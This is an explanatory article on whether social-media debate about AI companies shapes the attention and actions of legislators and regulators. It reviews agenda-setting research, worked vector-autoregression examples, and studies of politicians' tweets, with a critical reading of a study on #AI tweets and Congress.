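# The influence of social-media debate about AI companies on regulators and policymakers

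## What counts as influence on policy

Social-media debate about AI companies is the public argument, on sites such as X and Reddit, over how firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and sell AI. Engineers post examples of a model misbehaving, employees explain why they resigned, and campaigners ask readers to write to legislators about a bill. Governments have begun to draft laws for these companies and to investigate them under existing ones. Whether the posts affect these laws and investigations is a new version of an old question. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how newspapers and television shape what governments attend to. They call the subject agenda-setting, the process by which some issues, and not others, get attention from the public, the press or government.

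"Influence" is a loose word for what may follow a post. An official can respond in four ways, and they differ a great deal in consequence:

1. The official notices the issue: she, or someone on her staff, learns of it and spends time on it.
2. The official speaks about it, in a post of her own, an interview, a letter or a hearing.
3. The official changes position, backing something she used to oppose or taking a side where she had none.
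4. The official takes binding action, meaning a step with legal force, such as a vote that passes a law, an order to hand over documents, or a fine.

In an invented case, an engineer finds that a children's homework app, which runs on an AI company's chatbot, keeps recordings of the children's voices, and she posts the evidence on X. Two million people see it. An aide forwards it to his senator, who had never heard of the app. The senator reposts it with an angry comment and questions the company's chief executive about it at a hearing the following week. The post has led him to notice the issue and speak about it, but it has not changed his position, because he had co-sponsored a children's privacy bill a year earlier. That bill remains stalled because the committee's chair objects to an unrelated clause. The consumer protection agency looks into the app and drops the matter after finding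 that the parents had agreed to the recordings in terms that meet the law. A study of this case would find a large effect if it counted the senator's posts and none if it counted statutes and fines.

Speech is by far the easiest of the four to study, because every post and hearing is dated and can be counted. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) compared the topics that members of the US Congress and the public tweeted about, and found that the members followed more often than they led. They measured issue attention, which is how much an actor talks about or works on an issue, whatever position the actor takes. They did not examine whether the members then did what the public wanted. In *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, a study of Swiss politics, Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues (2021) group politicians' tweets with parliamentary questions as part of a "symbolic"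 agenda, which they expect to be more open to media influence than the "substantial" agenda of actual decisions.

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compared the problems that Americans named as most important in Gallup polls with what the institutions of the US government then did. They ranked the outputs by "friction", roughly the number of hurdles between a wish and a decision. They expected the public's priorities to show up more clearly where friction was low, and friction did account for most of the pattern. By the same reasoning, social-media debate should show up more readily in a post that a senator can write in a minute than in a statute, which has to get through committees and two chambers and then be signed.

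*Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, 2006) argues that when a government pays more attention to an issue, a serious change of policy becomes more likely. This contradicts an older school of political science, which held that politicians devote attention to issues precisely when they intend to do nothing about them. The paper treats attention as necessary for policy change but far from sufficient, so attention can matter even though it often leads to no change. But such studies often measure attention by congressional hearings, which take more work than a repost, so the finding may not apply to a senator's social-media posts.

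### Policymakers and regulators

The kind of official a post reaches determines which of the four outcomes it can plausibly produce. Policymakers are elected or appointed officials who make or propose rules, and their staff. Regulators are agencies or law officers that apply existing law to companies by investigating them, issuing orders or imposing fines.

Elected policymakers need votes and publicity, and Barberá and colleagues set out two views of how this affects their response to public opinion. In the first, politicians watch for shifts in opinion and adapt to them because they want to win the next election. In the second, most politicians care mainly about policy, know that most voters pay little attention, and track opinion to lead it. A viral post is useful to a legislator in either case, because it shows her what her voters are angry about or gives her material for something she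 already wanted to do.

Unlike a legislator, a regulator that wants to fine a company has to show that a particular law covers the conduct and that the conduct took place, with evidence that will survive an appeal. A large audience for a post helps with neither. A post that describes a fault anyone can reproduce, or names customers who lost money, may help with both, even if few people read it. Regulators therefore rely more than legislators do on the detail in a post and less on how many people see it.

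Some officials belong to both groups. US state attorneys general sue companies under state law, and most are elected. The European Commission proposes EU laws and also enforces some of them. In such cases, it helps to know which job the official was doing at the time.

### The technical communities and their routes to government

Much of the debate about AI companies comes from the technical community, meaning the engineers, researchers and close followers of AI who discuss it in public. They write newsletters and post on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, Hacker News (a link-sharing and discussion site run by the startup investor Y Combinator) and LessWrong (a forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI). Some of them work for the companies they discuss. They are few compared with the electorate, so their opinions should not be mistaken for public opinion.

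Writing with few readers can still affect policy. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, point to the history of child abuse as a political issue in the United States, where advocates used medical journals as well as the mass media to turn what Americans had regarded as a private family matter into a problem for government. The journals had few readers, but these included people whom officials trusted on the subject. Technical forums might work similarly for AI, though they have no peer review and officials have less reason to trust pseudonymous accounts.

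A post can reach an official directly, when she reads it herself or an aide passes it on. A journalist can build a story on it, an advocate can bring it to a meeting, and appointees from the technical community may still read the feeds they followed before taking office. Regulators can add it to a case file as a lead or as evidence, and organised campaigns can use it to prompt thousands of letters.

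### How an issue gets onto the agenda

Scholars distinguish the public agenda (what citizens think important), the media agenda (what the press covers) and the policy agenda (what government works on). The classic study linking the first two is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked them to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that gave the town nearly all its political news. The media's emphasis on the main issues matched the voters' almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study was based on the idea that the press has little influence on people's opinions but a good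 deal on which issues they think about.

Wolfe and colleagues complain that media scholars seldom go on to study how public concern affects government. A change in what the public worries about is not evidence that policy changed, or that it changed for that reason. Wolfe and colleagues think coverage affects officials much as it affects voters. It rarely changes policymakers' minds, but it can change what they focus on and keep their attention there.

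The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium offers an explanation of why focus matters so much. Its premise is that governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once. Small communities of specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups therefore handle most issues most of the time, out of public view, and policy barely changes. Occasionally an issue reaches the president and Congress as a whole. Newcomers with other ideas then get involved, and policy can change a great deal in a short time.

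An issue often escapes specialists' control when people start to see it in a new way. An issue frame is the aspect of an issue that a message stresses. Specialists kept control of civilian nuclear power while Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, but that control began to collapse once opponents had linked reactors to danger and environmental damage. AI has several competing frames, including economic growth, an ethical problem and a contest with China. The choice among them seems to matter. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises a study of Congress by Schiff, which found that public attention led policymakers' attention on AI's economic side but not on its ethical side. Reframing is also harder than it looks from outside. Wolfe and colleagues note that policy experts in Washington already know most of the arguments. A frame that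 is new to many readers on X may therefore be familiar to the people drafting a bill.

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, used the metaphor of three streams to explain when policy changes in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood. The streams run separately, and change becomes possible when they meet in a brief "policy window", often because a determined advocate brings them together. Proposals have to exist before the window opens, because attention has usually shifted by the time anyone has written one from scratch.

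Kingdon also distinguished between two groups of people involved in policymaking. Visible actors, such as the president, prominent legislators, party leaders and the press, have the most effect on the agenda, meaning the problems government takes up. Specialists, including civil servants, congressional staff and academics, have the most effect on the alternatives, meaning the solutions politicians choose from. Social-media posts can influence either group. If a viral thread about a chatbot that harmed a teenager has any effect, it is on the agenda. A long technical post on how to define a "frontier model" in law affects the alternatives, and might change only one definition in a bill, which a count of politicians' tweets would miss. Signé suggests that online communities now help technical solutions gain ground before established experts have agreed on them.

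Windows often open after a focusing event, which is sudden and visible and draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 is a standard example. Environmental and fishing advocates used the coverage to press their own account of the problem, and revisions of oil pollution law followed. Many disasters lead to no such change. Thomas Birkland, who made the main study of focusing events, found that the result depends on the policy field, including whether the cause of the harm is clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment.

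### Why action after a post does not prove influence

If a thread about an AI company spreads on Monday and a committee announces an inquiry on Thursday, the thread may have prompted the inquiry, but three other explanations would fit the same sequence.

A thread on X that precedes a committee inquiry may not have influenced it, because a common cause, such as a data leak, could have prompted both. The committee might have acted even without the thread. McCombs and Shaw faced the same objection in the study of voters that founded agenda-setting research. They reasonably answered that ordinary people could observe a presidential campaign almost only through the media, so they could hardly have been reacting to events on their own. That answer doesn't work for officials, who also have briefings, lobbyists, agency reports and direct contact with the companies. Common causes are therefore a bigger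 worry in research on posts and policymakers than in that study, especially during focusing events, when everyone's attention jumps at once.

Influence may also run from officials to posts. For example, an office might circulate a draft that someone leaks, and the technical community might argue about it for three days before the office publishes. *Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) cites an older American finding that, on three safety laws passed by the US Senate, *The New York Times* followed the legislative process instead of leading it. Kingdon came to the same opinion of the press in general after interviewing Washington insiders. Baumgartner and Jones found that coverage sometimes came before a rise in government attention and sometimes after it.

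The action may also have been under way before the posts appeared, with neither causing the other. Bills take months to draft and agencies often investigate in private, so an announcement that looks like a quick reaction may follow a year's work. Kingdon's account makes this likely, since it describes proposals being held until an opportunity arises. Even so, a post might bring the announcement forward. In a separate study of how bills become law, Wolfe found that media coverage affected the speed of the process but had no direct effect on whether a bill passed. A thread said to have "caused" a law may therefore have affected only when it passed.

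More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In the United States in the late 1960s, violent crime rose, major disorders broke out in cities, press coverage of crime increased, more people called crime the country's most important problem, and Congress held more hearings on it. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues tracked press coverage, public concern and hearings over those years, and conclude that no one can identify any of the three as the primary cause because each reinforced the others.

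Researchers often use vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts several time series from their own and each other's past values, to see which tends to move first. VAR deals fairly well with reverse causation. It is weaker at ruling out a common cause, and Barberá and colleagues, who rely on it, say they cannot rule out factors they did not observe. It can do very little to account for policy work already under way, because a staff member's draft doesn't appear in any public data until someone releases it. For a single bill or case, a dated document is better evidence, such as an early draft, an internal email or the form that opened the file.

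## Whether politicians follow public attention online

Social-media posts let researchers study what politicians usually do, across many issues and many days, whereas a leaked draft or an internal email can date one decision. For each group, such as Democrats in Congress or a sample of ordinary users, researchers calculate what share of the day's posts concerns a given issue. They then check whether a rise in one group's share tends to come before a rise in another's. On this test, members of the US Congress follow the public more than they lead it, and they follow their own party's supporters most closely.

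### How the test works

Most of these studies use vector autoregression. The simplest version has two series and one lag, meaning that it looks back one day. Let Cₜ be the percentage of congressional tweets on day t that concern some issue, and Pₜ the percentage of the public's tweets that concern it. The model is a pair of equations:

Cₜ = a + b·Cₜ₋₁ + c·Pₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Pₜ = d + f·Pₜ₋₁ + g·Cₜ₋₁ + vₜ

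Cₜ₋₁ and Pₜ₋₁ are the previous day's values. The constants a and d help set each group's normal level of attention, while b and f are the fractions of each group's own attention that carry over from one day to the next. The coefficient c is the number of points by which Congress's share rises today for each extra point in the public's share yesterday, and g measures the public's response to Congress in the same way. The terms uₜ and vₜ are changes in attention that could not be predicted from the previous day's tweets, such as a jump after an earthquake. Software finds the six constants that keep uₜ and vₜ as small as possible over the whole period.

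Suppose, using invented numbers, that b = 0.5, c = 0.2, f = 0.6 and g = 0.05, and that both groups start at their normal level. On day 0, the public's share jumps by 10 points. On day 1, Congress's share is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points above normal, and the public's is still 0.6 × 10 = 6 points above. On day 2, Congress's share is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 points above normal.

| Day | Public (points above normal) | Congress (points above normal) |
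|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.84 |

Researchers call the path in the last column an impulse response, and its running total, here about 6 points after three days, the cumulative impulse response. If Congress's share jumps by 10 points instead, the public's share rises by 0.5, 0.55 and 0.46 points on the next three days, about 1.5 in all. In this invented example, the public leads Congress four times as strongly as Congress leads the public.

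These results show prediction, which is weaker than causation. Statisticians use the misleading term "Granger-causes" when one series' past values improve forecasts of another beyond what the other's own past allows. A common cause such as a data leak can make c positive even if users have no influence on congressional offices, because users may tweet about the leak the same night and offices the next morning. Researchers can control for press coverage by adding it as a third series, but that doesn't help if the offices heard the news from a lobbyist. Daily data also cannot show the order of two events on the same day, so a senator's response to a post within the hour has little effect on c.

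Often neither side clearly leads. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) applies Granger tests to British MPs' and journalists' Twitter activity on four topics. Journalists clearly led MPs on COVID. On Ukraine, Brexit and the cost of living, each group's activity helped predict the other's.

### Whom members of Congress follow

Barberá and colleagues used the method on the 113th Congress (2013–2014). About 95% of its members had active Twitter accounts, and they sent 651,116 tweets, excluding retweets.

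The researchers collected almost 45 million tweets from four samples of the public. About 25,000 users, found through randomly generated account numbers, represented the general public. Another 10,000 followed at least one of five large news outlets and represented people attentive to current affairs. The last two samples were party supporters: 10,000 users who followed at least three Republican members of Congress and no Democrats, and 10,000 who followed at least three Democrats and no Republicans. The researchers also collected the tweets of the 36 largest US media outlets to account for the possibility that the press was leading everyone else.

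They sorted the tweets with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together without anyone naming the groups in advance. It produced 100 topics, 53 of them political and the rest on subjects such as Valentine's Day. Some issues, such as the 2013 government shutdown, were split into two topics because Republicans and Democrats had used different words for them. Keeping these topics separate would have made each party seem to follow its own supporters more than it did, so the researchers merged them, which left 46 issues.

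The researchers built the topics from tweets by members of Congress and then looked for those topics in everyone else's tweets. Issues that the public discussed but Congress completely ignored, which are the clearest failures of influence, would therefore hardly have shown up. A second run, with topics built from the tweets of all the groups, led to similar conclusions.

The VAR looked back seven days instead of one. Its estimates show how much more attention members paid to an issue, added up over 15 days, after a group of users raised its own attention from zero to 10% for one day:

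| Group that raised its attention | Response of Democrats in Congress | Response of Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the member's own party | about 3 points | about 3 points |
| Supporters of the other party | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

These are small numbers. Democrats in Congress sent about 420 tweets a day in total, so 3 points comes to roughly 13 tweets in two weeks. Barberá and colleagues still consider the responses meaningful because getting an issue onto the agenda is hard. When the rise in attention lasted, so did the response. Democrats in Congress gave an issue about 7 points more attention after a lasting rise among their supporters, and 4.5 points more after the same rise among the general public.

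Members of Congress also led public attention, but less strongly than they followed it. When Republican members' attention to an issue rose by 10 points, their supporters' attention rose by 1.25 points, less than half the increase among members after a 10-point rise among supporters. The general public hardly responded to Congress.

Politicians follow more than they lead when shifts in attention of the same size are compared. Large shifts are still more likely to begin with members of Congress, who talk about politics far more than ordinary users do, so the result does not mean that most issues start with the public. For the same reason, the general public has less influence in practice than the table suggests. In the table, random users had between half and two-thirds as much influence as party supporters, but they rarely devote 10% of their tweets to any political issue, and supporters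 do so more readily.

Barberá and colleagues also ran a separate model for each of the 46 issues. Democrats in Congress followed their supporters most on health-care reform and gun violence, and Republicans followed theirs most on the failures of the new health-insurance website and a scandal at the tax agency. Supporters had more influence on the issues they talked about most, but the researchers found no such pattern for the general public. But supporters did not dominate on every issue. Student debt was among the issues on which Democratic members most followed random users, and the use of force in Syria was among those on which Republican members did.

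News outlets' attention to an issue predicted Congress's later attention more strongly than the reverse. The outlets' attention also followed that of party supporters more than that of members of Congress, so supporters may have influenced members partly through the news.

### Tweets as a measure of attention

Barberá and colleagues used tweets as a proxy for attention, which is hard to measure directly, and say they did not set out to test whether Twitter moves Congress. They justified the proxy on the grounds that the issues Americans discuss on social media closely match the ones they name in surveys, and that members' tweets match their press releases. A user who is angry about student debt may tweet about it, phone her congressman and complain at a town hall. The model would pick up the tweet even if only the phone call influenced him.

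The study left out retweets to avoid inflating the match between politicians and the public. A post that a million people shared therefore counts the same as one that nobody read, so the study cannot show whether politicians respond more to posts that go viral. None of the 46 issues concerned AI, but other researchers have since studied AI with similar methods.

Barberá and colleagues expected their results to hold in later years because Twitter had become more central to American politics by 2019. The platform has since changed its owner, name and feed, so it is unclear how far the estimates still apply. The finding about supporters, however, rests on electoral incentives that still exist.

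### State legislatures and Swiss parties

Some of the same researchers have done a much larger study of US state legislators. *Bottom Up?* (2026), published in the *Journal of Politics*, draws on more than 122 million tweets from state and national lawmakers, local and national media, and members of the public in several states. The tweets date from 2018 and 2021, which allowed a comparison of Donald Trump's presidency with Joe Biden's.

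State legislators consistently responded to what members of Congress were discussing, and there was strong evidence that they also responded to people in their own states. Regional media had a moderate effect. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, adds that legislators were especially responsive to partisans who follow state politics closely. Neither president had a substantial effect on what state legislators talked about, nor did national outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

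The result on national media seems at odds with the congressional study, in which large outlets led members of both parties. National news may reach state legislators through the members of Congress who react to it, in which case the model would attribute its influence to Congress. If so, an argument about an AI company on national television would have little effect on a state's legislature unless it also interested the state's own activists or congressional delegation. This is a guess from the pattern of results, and the evidence behind it covers only what legislators talked about.

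Gilardi and colleagues applied the congressional study's design to Switzerland and got a less clear-cut result. They compared 2.78 million newspaper articles with about 6,500 tweets from party accounts and 210,000 from individual politicians, all from 2018 and 2019. The issues they studied were the environment, gender equality, Europe and immigration. They also included party press releases in the model, so that the effect of a press release would not be attributed to a tweet repeating it.

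The three agendas moved together, and with one exception, none led another more than it followed. When parties tweeted more about the environment, newspapers' attention to it rose by about 3 percentage points over the following week. Newspapers' effect on the parties was more than two points smaller. The environment was already the leading issue of the 2019 election campaign, after large climate strikes that the parties had not organised. Gilardi and colleagues had assumed that parties could do little to increase attention to such a prominent issue. They now suspect that the strikes made newspapers more receptive to what parties said about the environment, although they cannot confirm this by comparing four issues.

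Because the Swiss study has no data series for ordinary citizens, it neither supports nor contradicts the American finding that politicians follow the public. But it shows politicians and newspapers reacting to one another within days, which makes it harder to treat social media as an outside force acting on both.

### Learning from likes and retweets

The studies discussed so far all compare group totals. *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback* (Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens, 2024) instead follows individual politicians and the retweets and likes their own posts receive, a form of feedback that exists only on the platform. It covers 1.5 million tweets written between July 2016 and March 2019 by 1,265 members of Spain's national and regional parliaments. It concentrates on gender issues, which became a major subject in Spain in those years and led to a general strike in March 2018.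 Research assistants labelled about 20,000 tweets by hand, and a language model trained on them classified the rest.

Their explanation is reinforcement learning, the tendency to repeat whatever has paid off. A politician, they suppose, carries a rough estimate of how well each subject goes down with her audience. Call the estimate V. After each tweet on a subject she revises the estimate for that subject:

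new V = (1 − γ) × old V + γ × feedback

Feedback is the number of retweets, on a logarithmic scale, compared with what the same politician was usually getting at the time. A score of 0 is an ordinary tweet, and 1 is a tweet that did one standard deviation better. The constant γ (gamma) is the speed of learning, from just above 0 for someone who barely reacts to 1 for someone who remembers only her last tweet. A second equation turns the estimates into behaviour:

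share of tweets on gender = logistic(π + r × (V for gender − V for other issues))

The logistic function converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The term π (pi) is the politician's inclination to write about gender regardless of the response, and r measures how strongly she reacts to a subject's popularity.

In the best fit to the Spanish data, γ is about 0.07, so each tweet moves a politician's estimate about 7% of the way towards the latest result. In a hypothetical case, a politician's estimates for gender and for other issues both start at zero, and her tweets on gender begin to do two standard deviations better than usual. Her estimate for gender is 0.14 after one such tweet and just over 1 after ten, if her estimate for other issues hasn't moved.

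The main result is that politicians give gender 7.7% more attention when the estimate for gender is one unit above the estimate for other issues. This relative increase amounted to 1 percentage point more of female politicians' tweets and a quarter of a point more of male politicians'. The hypothetical politician would need ten very successful tweets to reach a one-unit gap, so politicians learn slowly, and one viral post should not change much.

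Several checks make a coincidence unlikely. Schöll and colleagues controlled for constant differences between politicians and for months when everyone tweets about gender, such as the month of International Women's Day. When they replaced each politician's estimates with those of another politician of the same sex for the same month, the effect disappeared. Politicians were evidently tracking the response to their own posts rather than a shared mood. This is the closest thing to evidence that the platform itself changes what politicians say.

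The study is still observational. A politician who becomes her party's spokeswoman on equality may write more and better tweets about it. The result held up in a model with a separate time trend for each politician, which accounts well for gradual changes but less well for sudden ones like a new job.

Learning from feedback seems to be a minor influence beside what politicians already care about. *Politician-Citizen Interactions and Dynamic Representation* (Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens, 2021), an earlier version of the work, simulates two politicians who begin by giving gender half of their messages. One gets twice as large a reward for the subject as the other, and by the model's formula they end up at about 73% and 62%. But the simulation sets r at 1, and the estimate from the real data is about 0.09. In the Spanish parliaments, women gave gender 11.2% of their tweets and men 3.4%. With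 the published estimates in the same formula, the difference in feedback explains less than 2% of that gap on the scale the model uses. The rest would come from the politicians' own inclinations. Schöll and colleagues think their estimates are low because they use only month-to-month changes within each politician's record, but feedback would still be a minor influence if the true figure were several times larger.

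The people who give the feedback are also self-selected. Politicians can't see how their followers differ from their voters, and probably can't fully correct for the difference even when they know it exists. Schöll and colleagues leave open whether feedback changes what politicians do offline.

In a dispute over an AI company, a senator gets feedback from the likes and retweets on her own posts. An engineer's thread gives her no such feedback, however many people read it. If she quotes the thread and gets ten times her usual retweets, she learns that the subject interests her audience, and may come back to it.

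Feedback may affect tone as well as subject. Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, fitted a linear model to more than 1.5 million tweets that MPs in Britain, Spain and Greece sent in 2021. Engagement with their positive and negative messages predicted the sentiment of what they posted next. Opposition members reacted more to engagement with negative messages, and members of the government to engagement with positive ones.

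Other work suggests that audiences reward blame. *Blameocracy* (2025) found that tweets blaming someone make up 15% of politicians' tweets but receive nearly 40% of the retweets. Popular politicians blaming more could explain some of this gap, but blame still had an advantage after the researchers controlled for the politician, topic and day. Legislators who post about AI companies will therefore tend to get more retweets for accusing one than for explaining a bill, which would encourage accusations if legislators do repeat what spreads.

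### Evidence from natural experiments

A natural experiment gets closer to cause and effect because it uses an outside event that gives some people and not others access to the platform, for reasons that have little to do with the politicians under study. *Social Media and the Behavior of Politicians* (Bessone, Campante and colleagues, 2022) uses the arrival of 3G mobile networks in different parts of Brazil, which gave people there easier access to Facebook, and combines it with a record of everything federal legislators did on the platform.

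Legislators used Facebook heavily, posted about policy as well as personal matters, and aimed their posts at particular places. Bessone and colleagues found that as internet access spread, legislators increased their online engagement, above all with places where they already had a large share of the vote. Offline, however, they shifted speeches and earmarked spending away from newly connected places within their base of support. The online result resembles the one for Congress, where members paid most attention to people who already backed them, but the offline result does not. The study measures the effect of voters getting online, which is a bigger change than another argument among people who were already online.

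The most direct recent experiment on X studied nearly 5,000 users rather than politicians. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that switching on the "For You" feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts, may move users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect lasted after they returned to a chronological feed. Politicians who follow their supporters' attention on X may therefore be following attention that the feed has already shaped. The experiment does not show whether legislators who use the same feed change their own views.

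## Posts about AI and attention in Congress

Unlike the studies of politicians' tweets described so far, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, treated AI as an issue of its own. Using tweets from 2017 to 2019, he found that when the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress did too. The effect was one or two extra tweets a week across all of Congress. It appeared for AI in general and for its economic aspects, but not for its ethics or for competition with China.

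### How the study sorted the tweets

To represent the public, Schiff collected 4,895,518 tweets with the hashtag #AI. For Congress, he found accounts for 639 of the 645 people who served in those years and used each member's most-followed one. These accounts sent about 1.1 million tweets. Schiff identified 1,477 of them as being about AI, using a list of terms that included "machine learning", "facial recognition", "deepfake" and "self-driving". Fewer than half of the members, 291, wrote any of these AI tweets. For the press, he used the 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned "artificial intelligence".

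He then sorted the messages into three issue frames by keyword. Words such as "growth", "invest" and "productivity" marked the innovation frame. "Bias", "privacy", "harm" and "safe" marked the ethics frame, and "China", "arms race" and "national security" marked the competition frame. One keyword was enough to place a message in a frame, so a message could fall under several frames or none.

| Frame | Public tweets | Congressional tweets | *Times* articles |
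|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are high because a long article is likely to contain at least one keyword from each list. Schiff checked the lists by classifying 1,000 tweets from the public and 1,000 from Congress by hand. The lists did well overall but worst on the public's ethics tweets, missing 30% of them.

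Because members tweeted about AI so rarely, he counted tweets by the week and not by the day. His main model is a regression with one group's weekly count on each side:

Congress's tweets this week = β₀ + β₁ × the public's tweets this week + error

In almost every case he analyzed the change from one week to the next instead of the raw count. Otherwise two series that were both growing would seem linked even if they were unrelated. He also let the errors depend on those of earlier weeks, a technique called ARIMA. As a check, he fitted a vector autoregression that included all three groups and used data from the previous two weeks.

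### One or two extra tweets a week

These are the main model's estimates of what happened in Congress when the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation, which is roughly the size of an ordinary weekly swing:

| Subject of the tweets | Extra congressional tweets that week | Reported weekly average | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
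| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. By that standard, the public's tweets predicted tweets by Congress only for AI as a whole and for innovation.

Press coverage mattered too, though less. A similar rise in *Times* articles was associated with 0.87 more congressional tweets, an increase of 13.1% (p = 0.024). Coverage also rose by 8.5% when members tweeted more. *Times* coverage and activity among the #AI public were barely correlated, which is a little surprising if the public gets its AI news from the press.

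The vector autoregression results were consistent with this. Public attention accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI and the press for another 4–5%, leaving about 85% unexplained by either.

Some percentages in the table may be unreliable because they are based on weekly averages that don't match the study's totals. Congress's 1,477 tweets over 157 weeks come to 9.4 a week, not 6.66. The *Times* average is also about half what the number of articles implies, while the public's average fits. Schiff does not explain the difference. If 9.4 is right, the headline increase is about 16% instead of 22.4%. The estimate of 1.49 extra tweets doesn't depend on the average, so it is the safer figure to quote. A separate model that followed each member individually gave a similar estimate of 1.10 extra tweets a week across Congress.

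He ran that second model again on two smaller groups. The 306 members who tweeted most in general supposedly sent 6.23 extra tweets a week, and the 42 who had tweeted about AI at least ten times sent 5.45. Neither group can gain more than Congress as a whole unless the remaining members cut back by four or five tweets a week whenever the public got more interested, which makes no sense. Schiff takes the larger effects as a sign that the influence may run directly through social media. That conclusion needs better support, particularly because he chose the 42 members by how often they tweeted about AI, which is what he was trying to explain.

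### Whether the public moved first

A model that compares counts from the same week cannot show whether the public or Congress tweeted first within that week. Schiff's main reason for thinking that the public led is that the public's tweets rose by only 2.4% when members of Congress tweeted more.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one would expect a lopsided result even without influence in either direction. In a plain regression on a single week's data, a one-standard-deviation rise in one series predicts a change in the other equal to their correlation times the other's standard deviation. Congress's count is jumpy because it comes from a few dozen busy offices, while the public's is smooth because it comes from tens of thousands of hashtag users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation is 0.3 and that the standard deviation is 75% of the average for Congress's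 count and 8% for the public's. A one-standard-deviation rise in the public's tweets then predicts 22.5% more tweets from Congress, and the same rise in Congress's predicts 2.4% more from the public, whoever moved first. Schiff's models are somewhat more elaborate, but the p-values for the two directions are 0.003 and 0.002, which suggests that both were picking up the same link.

Schiff also tried predicting Congress's tweets from the public's tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, leaving out the current week. The effects shrank and were no longer significant. That would happen if members responded within a few days, as Barberá and colleagues found using daily data on all issues. It would also happen if a White House announcement or a product launch prompted both groups to tweet in the same week.

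Schiff acknowledges this second possibility and warns against a causal reading. But he argues that members of Congress and the public would hear about AI from few sources besides the media and each other. That is plausible for the public but hard to accept for members, who also hear from lobbyists and agencies.

The vector autoregression should be better at showing the direction of influence, since it uses data from past weeks. But the technique he used to interpret it must attribute any movement that two series share within a week to one of them, based on an order the researcher chooses. Part of the 9–10% may therefore be the same-week link counted again.

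### The people who use #AI

Schiff defines the public as people who used a particular hashtag. He describes them as having a heightened interest in AI, and cites research suggesting that such an audience is younger, more male, more urban and better educated than the general population. He defends the choice by arguing that such people are also more likely to vote, attend hearings and contact their representatives.

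People who tweet with #AI probably resemble the industry more than the electorate. Hashtags help strangers find a post, which is useful to people promoting a product, conference or newsletter. About four times as many of the #AI tweets concerned innovation as ethics, which Schiff attributes to the kind of people who discuss AI on social media, as distinct from the academics and campaigners who specialise in its ethics. Engineers debating a model's behaviour with each other have little reason to add #AI, so much of the technical community's debate may also be missing from the data.

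This changes what the main result can be evidence for. If members of Congress were responding to anyone, they may have been responding to enthusiasm from the technology business, much of which would have reached their offices through other channels at the same time.

### What the result for ethics means for safety arguments

This study would have counted arguments about AI safety mostly as ethics, because its ethics list included "safe", "harm", "threat" and "trust". Taken at face value, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a surge of posts about the dangers of AI will get Congress to discuss them. Schiff suggests that politicians may be listening only to messages they already find acceptable, or that the public may care more about what AI can do for the economy than about its risks.

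A third reading is that the effect exists but the study was too small to detect it. Members sent only two or three ethics tweets a week. Based on the p-value, the margin of error is roughly 0.35 tweets in either direction, so the true effect could be slightly below zero or as high as 0.6 tweets a week. The upper end is larger than the estimate for innovation. The innovation effect is distinguishable from zero and the ethics effect is not, but that doesn't establish that Congress responds less to ethics than to innovation.

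The measurements also make any link between the public's ethics tweets and Congress's look weaker, because missing 30% of the public's ethics tweets adds noise to that series. Congress's tweets about facial recognition counted as AI tweets whether or not they used the word AI, but a citizen's complaint about facial recognition counted only if it included the hashtag #AI. If the public argued about racial bias in police cameras without using #AI and members then took up the subject, Schiff's model would have included the members' tweets but not the public tweets that prompted them.

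The model measures changes from one week to the next, so it would mostly miss a slow effect. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of Congress's AI tweets that raised ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, the largest change in the data. The public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. A small group of researchers, reporters and campaigners may have persuaded members that AI was an ethical issue, and the much larger number of people tweeting #AI probably didn't. The small group's posts would have almost no effect on a count that weights every tweet equally.

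The study does not cover arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame, which combines some ethical concerns with the fear of human extinction, became prominent only in the 2020s. His data end almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They also include only tweets, and a member who never tweeted about bias may still have voted for a bill against it.

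### Whom legislators say they listen to

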